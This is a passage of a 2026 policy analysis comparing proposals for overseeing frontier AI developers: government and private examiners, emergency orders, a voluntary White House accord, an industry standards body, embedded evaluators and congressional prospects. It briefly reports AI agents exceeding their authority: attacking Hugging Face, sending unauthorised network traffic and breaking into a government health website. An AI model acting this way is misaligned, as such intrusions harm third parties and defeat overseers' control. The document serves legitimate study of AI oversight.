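ARI's private examiners are independent verification organizations (IVOs), like those California plans to accredit. ARI doesn't think a healthy market for them exists yet, so the government would conduct every examination in the first phase. One team would test models, and another would work alongside each developer, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Both teams are needed because a test could show that a model had crossed a threshold without the developer responding, and an inspection could reveal that the developer had never run its tests.

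In the second phase, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both examine the developer for each kind of risk. In the third, two IVOs would carry out the examinations, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. In either phase, a marked difference between the two reports would prompt a review. Bank supervisors learned a lot from a similar comparison of banks' risk estimates.

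The phases would advance separately for each of five risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An official would first have to certify, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited IVOs existed in that field. Testing for cyberattacks might reach the third phase while testing for loss of control remained in the first.

Five developers and five risks would make 25 pairs to examine in each cycle. The government would conduct 25 examinations in the first phase. In the second it would still conduct 25, and IVOs would add 25 more. In the third, IVOs would conduct all 50 except for a share for every risk that the government would keep permanently. ARI doesn't set the size of that share. If it were a fifth, officials would do ten of the 50, or two for each risk.

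This permanent share would keep government examiners in practice and give them results to compare with the IVOs' work. The government would also keep inspecting IVOs, settling disagreements between them, writing standards for unfamiliar dangers and conducting special investigations. If an IVO market never developed, the first phase could continue.

ARI also tries to keep the IVOs independent. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, with a limit on how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer. IVOs would rotate, and rules would restrict examiners from taking jobs at companies they had examined. IVOs might receive some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would lose it as the system came to depend on their work.

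Under ARI's plan, the whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would give developers leverage because the government's own powers would expire, whereas Parliament had leverage over the East India Company because the company's charter needed renewal. In the eighth year, a company that disliked the rules could lobby Congress to delay renewal instead of lobbying for repeal.

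### The emergency order

The regulator's standards might not anticipate a new danger, so ARI would give senior officials in named offices emergency power to stop development, internal use or release, require particular safeguards, or recall a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal.

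Suppose this is the law in March 2027. On Thursday the 4th, a government examiner finds that a model released two weeks earlier can take control of the software in a common type of water-treatment plant if a user spreads the work across several accounts. Neither the federal standard nor the developer's framework covers this kind of attack, so the examiner must report the finding immediately. At 6 p.m. on Friday the 5th, the responsible official orders the developer to switch off the model's ability to operate other computers, while leaving the rest of the service running.

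The order will lapse at 6 p.m. on Monday the 8th unless the government acts, and the developer could then restore the feature. Government lawyers file a petition at noon that day, so the restriction continues. ARI doesn't specify how long the next period lasts, so this example uses a statutory limit of 14 days from the petition. Without a ruling, the order will lapse at noon on Monday the 22nd.

The judge hears the case on the 15th. If the examiners show that the attack works on real equipment and that many plants are still exposed, the judge will probably uphold the order, and the developer can appeal while it works on a fix. If the developer shows that the plants repaired the flaw the previous week, the harm is no longer imminent and the order should end, so the developer will have lost one feature for ten days.

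The 72-hour limit is therefore less strict than it sounds. It forces the government to go to court, but filing the petition is enough to keep the order in force. In this example, a baseless order could last almost 17 days if the court didn't rule, nearly as long as the 18 days of the June export controls. The length of the second period matters more than that of the first, and a legislature would have to set it carefully. The legislature should also prevent officials from reissuing the same order when it lapses.

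Still, the procedure would have changed the June case. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on a Friday afternoon and would have had to explain it to a judge by Monday. Anthropic offers legislators a similar option, in which a temporary restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Another part of ARI's plan could be more restrictive than the emergency power. Developers' frameworks would have to include conditions for stopping. In ARI's example, a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate should halt development or release until it is settled. ARI doesn't say who may raise such a dispute or how soon the regulator must settle it. If the government is slow, this provision could hold back a model that OpenAI's plan would allow the developer to release.

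### Capture and the cost of entering

Many critics of an industry body worry about FINRA's record. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" and did not use it in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. An AI body might be just as reluctant to embarrass the companies that pay for it.

Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funds would support the people who define what "safe" means. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, and developers would have to commit both money and access for several years so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Thomas would fund his SRO through a charge on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. This would reduce each developer's influence but not eliminate it,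 since Google both sells computing power and develops models.

Control over the tests may matter more than money. Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with developers on these testing methods and use measurements they supply, so the industry could shape the standard without formally writing it. Khan proposes accepting the industry's technical help but publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body. Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

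Critics also object to the subjects the plans leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Khan makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose definition of safety covers catastrophes but omits fraud, discrimination and privacy. A narrow remit is defensible for a new agency with few experts, but harder to defend if the same law stops states from acting on the neglected harms.

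The plans differ on state laws. Under OpenAI's plan, federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Khan warns that Congress might pass the override first and leave the country with neither working state rules nor a working federal system. Anthropic's plan would allow Congress to override state laws only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. ARI's plan would let developers satisfy an equivalent or weaker state rule by complying with a federal one, but states could still demand more.

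Large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires, as Axios points out. A start-up would have to acquire them just as it reached the frontier. Most of the plans try to spare smaller companies. ARI's plan covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's sets the computing threshold at 10^25 operations but applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

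Thomas replies that compliance costs little compared with frontier computing. That is probably true of the fees, but a three-month delay could still ruin a company with one product and little cash. Thomas would also have the supervisor set the membership threshold, because established developers would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Khan wants the law to specify who pays for compliance, which is sensible because it would make the effect on newcomers much easier to judge.

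### State expertise and the case against licensing

Private checking may weaken the government that relies on it. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argued this in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, 2025), about an early version of California's SB 813 that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. If private bodies did the technical work, he argued, officials would have less reason to understand it or stay in touch with experts, and would be poorly prepared for an emergency, when only the government has the power to intervene. Leicht would accept private governance only if the state also seriously expanded its own abilities.

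ARI would address this directly by having the government permanently conduct a share of examinations, but the government would still have to hire the examiners. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much, which is one of his main reasons for preferring an SRO. If he is right about pay, an SRO could make the problem worse by recruiting the few specialists the government has. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, and OpenAI would give CAISI more flexible hiring powers. Khan doubts that such powers would close the gap with industry pay.

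Khan also questions whether a private market is needed while there are only about five frontier developers. Governments usually accredit private assessors when they can't handle the volume themselves. With so few companies, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. ARI expects the work to outgrow such a team eventually, as the number of developers, models and internal uses rises.

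Dean Ball objected that the licensing he saw emerging in June lacked a clear standard and that officials lacked expertise. The later plans address the first objection better than the second. With published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal, a developer would know how to get a decision, but these measures wouldn't make the tests valid. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is still no settled science of assessing frontier models, and recommend certifying a developer's continuing procedures instead of a single test result.

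The choice of who has to prove what needs care because it affects which mistakes a poor test is likely to cause. Under Hassabis's eventual system and Thomas's, a developer must pass a test before releasing a model, so a poor test could keep a harmless model off the market. Under ARI's emergency procedure, the government must produce evidence of severe harm, so a poor test is more likely to let a dangerous model through. Requiring developers to pass a test suits dangers that examiners can measure fairly well, such as the ability to break into a network. For loss of control, where researchers disagree about what to measure, a compulsory pass mark would be hard to justify, but waiting for proof of imminent harm might also be a mistake.

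### Open-weight and foreign models

All six plans work best for a developer in the United States that runs its models on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or see how people use them, so incident reports and recall orders lose most of their value. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn described as almost equal to the best American models. An American developer facing an emergency order could fairly question whether the order would do any good if users could get the same ability elsewhere.

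Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models, open or closed, wherever they came from. Thomas explains how that might work. American cloud companies and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a register of those that had passed its tests, paid for with public money. A company that deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Foreign developers would have no vote in the SRO, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

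Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still obtain a foreign model, but argues that the rules would reach businesses, which account for most use and much of the risk. The rules would probably reduce accidents in legitimate companies, but would do little against a criminal group, which has no reason to consult a register and can run the weights on its own machines. Foreign governments could also build models for their own armed forces without caring about access to American customers.

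Google hopes that countries will eventually agree to recognise one another's tests. Until then, the defensive measures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans are the more practical response. Both plans include investment in stronger protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps whichever country the model comes from. Anthropic warns that many of these measures take years to build. A government that can delay a domestic release by a month should use the time to repair vulnerable systems, since it may not be able to delay the foreign model that follows.

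### Organisations that use the models

A hospital or bank that gives an AI system access to its records is also making a safety decision. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that debates about frontier AI focus too much on the company that makes the model. He thinks the organisation that authorises a particular action, such as changing a live computer system or sending out customer data, and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. A developer knows its model but usually doesn't know that organisation's contracts, local law or approval procedures.

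Wang compared policy frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and found that they mostly spread responsibility between developers and users. The EU placed more responsibility on developers than the others did, but it also gives duties to organisations that deploy high-risk systems. Wang used the comparison to support a system he had proposed earlier, in which each important AI action carries a record of who approved it and why. Some of his criteria, such as whether a method works across different suppliers' software, favour that system.

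The state could keep control over releases under his argument, since he accepts strong authority over developers where frontier capabilities are dangerous. His principle also supports that authority. If an organisation should decide because it bears the consequences, it has a weaker claim when other people bear them. A bank may reasonably choose whether an AI system can approve the bank's loans, but it shouldn't have the final say over a model that could disable other banks.

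The plans nevertheless cover little of what happens after a model reaches a customer. OpenAI would match safeguards to where people use a model and bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. Thomas would regulate companies that deploy foreign and open-weight models. None of the six plans would require an electricity company to retest an approved American model before connecting it to a power station's controls, although the developer's tests may have involved nothing like those controls.

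## The White House accord and the industry's own standards body, September to December 2026

Congress had passed none of the summer's plans when President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. The agreement leaves the companies in charge of nearly every safety decision. Three of the companies were already planning their own standards body, and by 30 November the leaders of two were again calling for tighter rules.

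### What the companies signed

The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

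Each company makes four commitments. It will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and that stop them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator will also check them. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the wording on hacking followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

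The accord mainly affects testing, one of the eight safety decisions. A company has to bring in an outside auditor, but it chooses the auditor, and the accord sets no minimum for time or access. The auditor provides compliance assurance by assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer could therefore get a clean report if its filters were designed to stop half of all attack requests and did so.

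Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, where to set its thresholds, and whether to train, use or release a model, and no outsider can halt a model. The auditors report to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to share their findings with officials or the public.

The board committee is a sensible idea because it puts directors who don't run the business in charge of monitoring, much as Fama and Jensen recommended. But OpenAI already had a board committee for safety when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

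The accord gives the government no duties or powers. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that, over time, it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

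The promises that developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023 give some reason for doubt. The text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* includes a promise of outside testing for biological and cyber dangers, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have now made that promise twice. The accord adds the internal team and the board committee but omits the 2023 promise to publish reports on what each model can do, one of the few commitments outsiders could check.

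One signatory shares this worry about voluntary promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his later proposals.

### Whether a regulator could enforce the accord

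The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a public promise might have legal force even if the accord itself has none. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts this possibility in the accord's favour. Promises about plain facts would be easiest to enforce. If a company said it had an outside auditor but had never hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, because the company can argue that its controls were robust and failed anyway.

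The FTC may also be reluctant. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will, and this president has said that AI companies should police themselves. A company on bad terms with the White House might have more to fear from the FTC than a company on good terms that had broken the same promise.

The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility. Developers can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and if something goes wrong, the audit records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an unforeseen accident. But the experience with credit-rating agencies makes the freedom to choose look less attractive, because those agencies also depended on the firms they judged.

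Its criticisms of the accord are more persuasive. A new developer that hasn't signed would face no clear consequence for ignoring it, and smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might one day treat as the industry's standard of care. The accord also doesn't define what the government may do if a company breaks its commitments. Officials might sue, or they might use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June. This vagueness gives companies flexibility, but the Cato Institute warns that it also gives the executive wide latitude to punish developers with little justification.

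### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI had said publicly that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as modelled on FINRA, the American regulator for brokers. On 24 September the technology news site The Information reported a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which had not independently verified the report. By early December there was no reliable evidence that the companies had founded the authority.

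A Chinese summary of The Information's report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, gives the most detail on what SAFA would do. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The last two tasks would fill gaps in the accord, which requires "robust" controls and an auditor but does not define the controls or specify who is qualified to audit. However, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed the accord, are not among SAFA's founders, so the industry could end up with two sets of standards.

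The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. Extra testers would help, provided SAFA did not recruit them from CAISI. Nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

There are few people to hire. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

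Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private regulator. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea, and the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress was also moving slowly ahead of the November elections, and the lack of government action was largely why the industry went first.

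Zuckerberg had no such objection to the accord, which leaves the controls inside each company. He called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in SAFA's first round of assessments, although they could be covered later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for deciding which models needed assessment. Some people in the industry fear that this would let three leading companies write entry requirements for their competitors. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body, cautioned that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry.

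SAFA would also lack FINRA's compulsory membership and supervising agency, and Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers it would have. A developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. The plan is closer here to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, than to FINRA. The nuclear operators' institute did better than Responsible Care despite having no legal powers, but a federal agency backed it.

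A purely private body with no power over companies that refuse to join mostly avoids the constitutional objections to delegating public power. Competition law still restricts what rivals may agree on. SAFA could probably publish testing standards, but an agreement to slow down together would be riskier without the government's approval.

Congress could later put SAFA under an agency, as it did with the electricity industry's standards body, NERC, though only after a major blackout.

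### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei had proposed another kind of outside check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that each should give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

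Access of this kind could catch problems that a test before release would miss. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator with access to the same records might have asked about the traffic sooner, though an outsider could also have missed its significance, as the company's engineers did.

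The tasks Amodei lists for embedded evaluators don't include stopping anything. He cites the supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent, but those supervisors represent a state that can order the bank to change, whereas an embedded evaluator from METR is there because the developer agreed to it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the central weakness of current AI oversight. It says that at most developers an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act.

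They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can block a decision, and who is responsible for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check? A satisfactory answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping power that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's release of Astra would fail the requirement for a named person, since the company never said who made the decision.

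Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps. A developer would first publish its answers, which it could do without anyone's agreement. It would then sign a contract letting an outside supervisor stop its work, and a law would eventually make the arrangement permanent. The contract is the most interesting step because a developer could give an evaluator a veto without waiting for Congress. Such a veto would be harder to honor than a promise of employee-like access, and a company might try to renegotiate it just before an important launch.

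They argue for starting small, using a survey of fifty older safeguards, from football referees to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. However, the survey probably leaves out many single rules that led nowhere, because it lists safeguards that lasted.

They also warn against judging a supervisor by how often it stops something, and suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. The Board of Control's record supports them, since the Board rarely had to alter the East India Company's formal drafts because the Company had already written them to suit it.

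### Promises and plans outside the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more abroad than they did at the White House. They were among ten companies, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, that signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when things go wrong. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed.

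The accord has no promise to shut anything down, so this one is a real addition. But if the developer decides when things have gone wrong, the promise adds little to what the company could already do. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Australia plans to use legislation instead. On 10 November its government announced compulsory rules for frontier developers that operate there, with a new regulator to enforce them. On the same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not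 yet published a draft law or decided which companies the law would cover.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for on 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the most advanced models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept pace.

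The waiting period would restrict when developers can use a new model in their own research, a decision that the state laws leave almost entirely to them. If a developer finished training such a model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to improve the next one until at least 30 April, which would give evaluators time to examine it. The rule would be hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company, because nobody else would see how the researchers were using the model.

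Anthropic has started to apply some of this to itself, but less strictly. According to InfoCom, it plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day wait that bound only Anthropic could erase most of its lead, which helps explain why the company wants a law.

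Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their proposal goes further than Amodei's in one respect, since it concerns how capable AI should ever become and not just how fast it gets there. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the limits as flexible, so it would matter who could adjust them.

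Amodei's principles are broader than a draft bill that Anthropic had already shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term catastrophe that meets the threshold in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). It would cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and a developer's loss of control over its model.

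Only the Commerce Department could use this power, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would register with the department, review each developer regularly, and report any imminent danger of these kinds within 72 hours.

This procedure would have prevented an order like the one in June, which shut down two models with an unpublished letter. It is slower than the emergency power that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, which would let an order take effect before a judge saw it. If attackers were already using a model, the department would need a judge who could rule within hours.

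The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, whereas Amodei now wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or the draft may reflect what the company thought could pass.

Some politicians consider both versions too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would take the most important decision away from developers and reserve it for the state. Officials would still need a way to recognise a superintelligent system before a company had finished building it.

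David Sacks, who had passed on the industry's objections to Trump's draft order in May, attacked Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026, summarizing an Axios report). Karpf (2026) had made a related point in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that competition made the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it has since done.

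The charge of regulatory capture is strongest where Anthropic drafts the details, such as who must register and which dangers count. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would bind Anthropic whenever it had the most capable new model. Anthropic's interest is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it does not justify having no rules.

### The election and the president's veto

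The elections in November made a federal law more likely. The Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on dangers from AI and favours strong regulation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so an AI bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican votes. That seems achievable, since some Republican senators, such as Josh Hawley, already want Congress to act.

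Trump opposes binding rules, partly because he fears they would help China catch up. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republicans in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks winning those votes would be very hard at the current level of public concern unless Congress weakened the rules so much that they did little.

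Narrower measures might get enough votes. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring developers to protect their model weights from theft, and sees signs of broad support for protecting whistleblowers and for compulsory incident reports to Congress. The state would learn more about what developers do from these measures, but they would not in themselves let it overrule a decision to release a model.

Congress can also attach measures to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. At the end of November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add three bills on technology exports to this year's version, according to The Business Times. Amodei supports all three, but they concern matters such as who may buy advanced chips, not how American developers manage their own models. For a later bill, 80,000 Hours suggests proper funding for CAISI, which would need more staff under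 almost any plan for federal testing. Congress could also hold hearings, which don't need the president's signature, and ask developers under oath about safety tests they chose not to publish.
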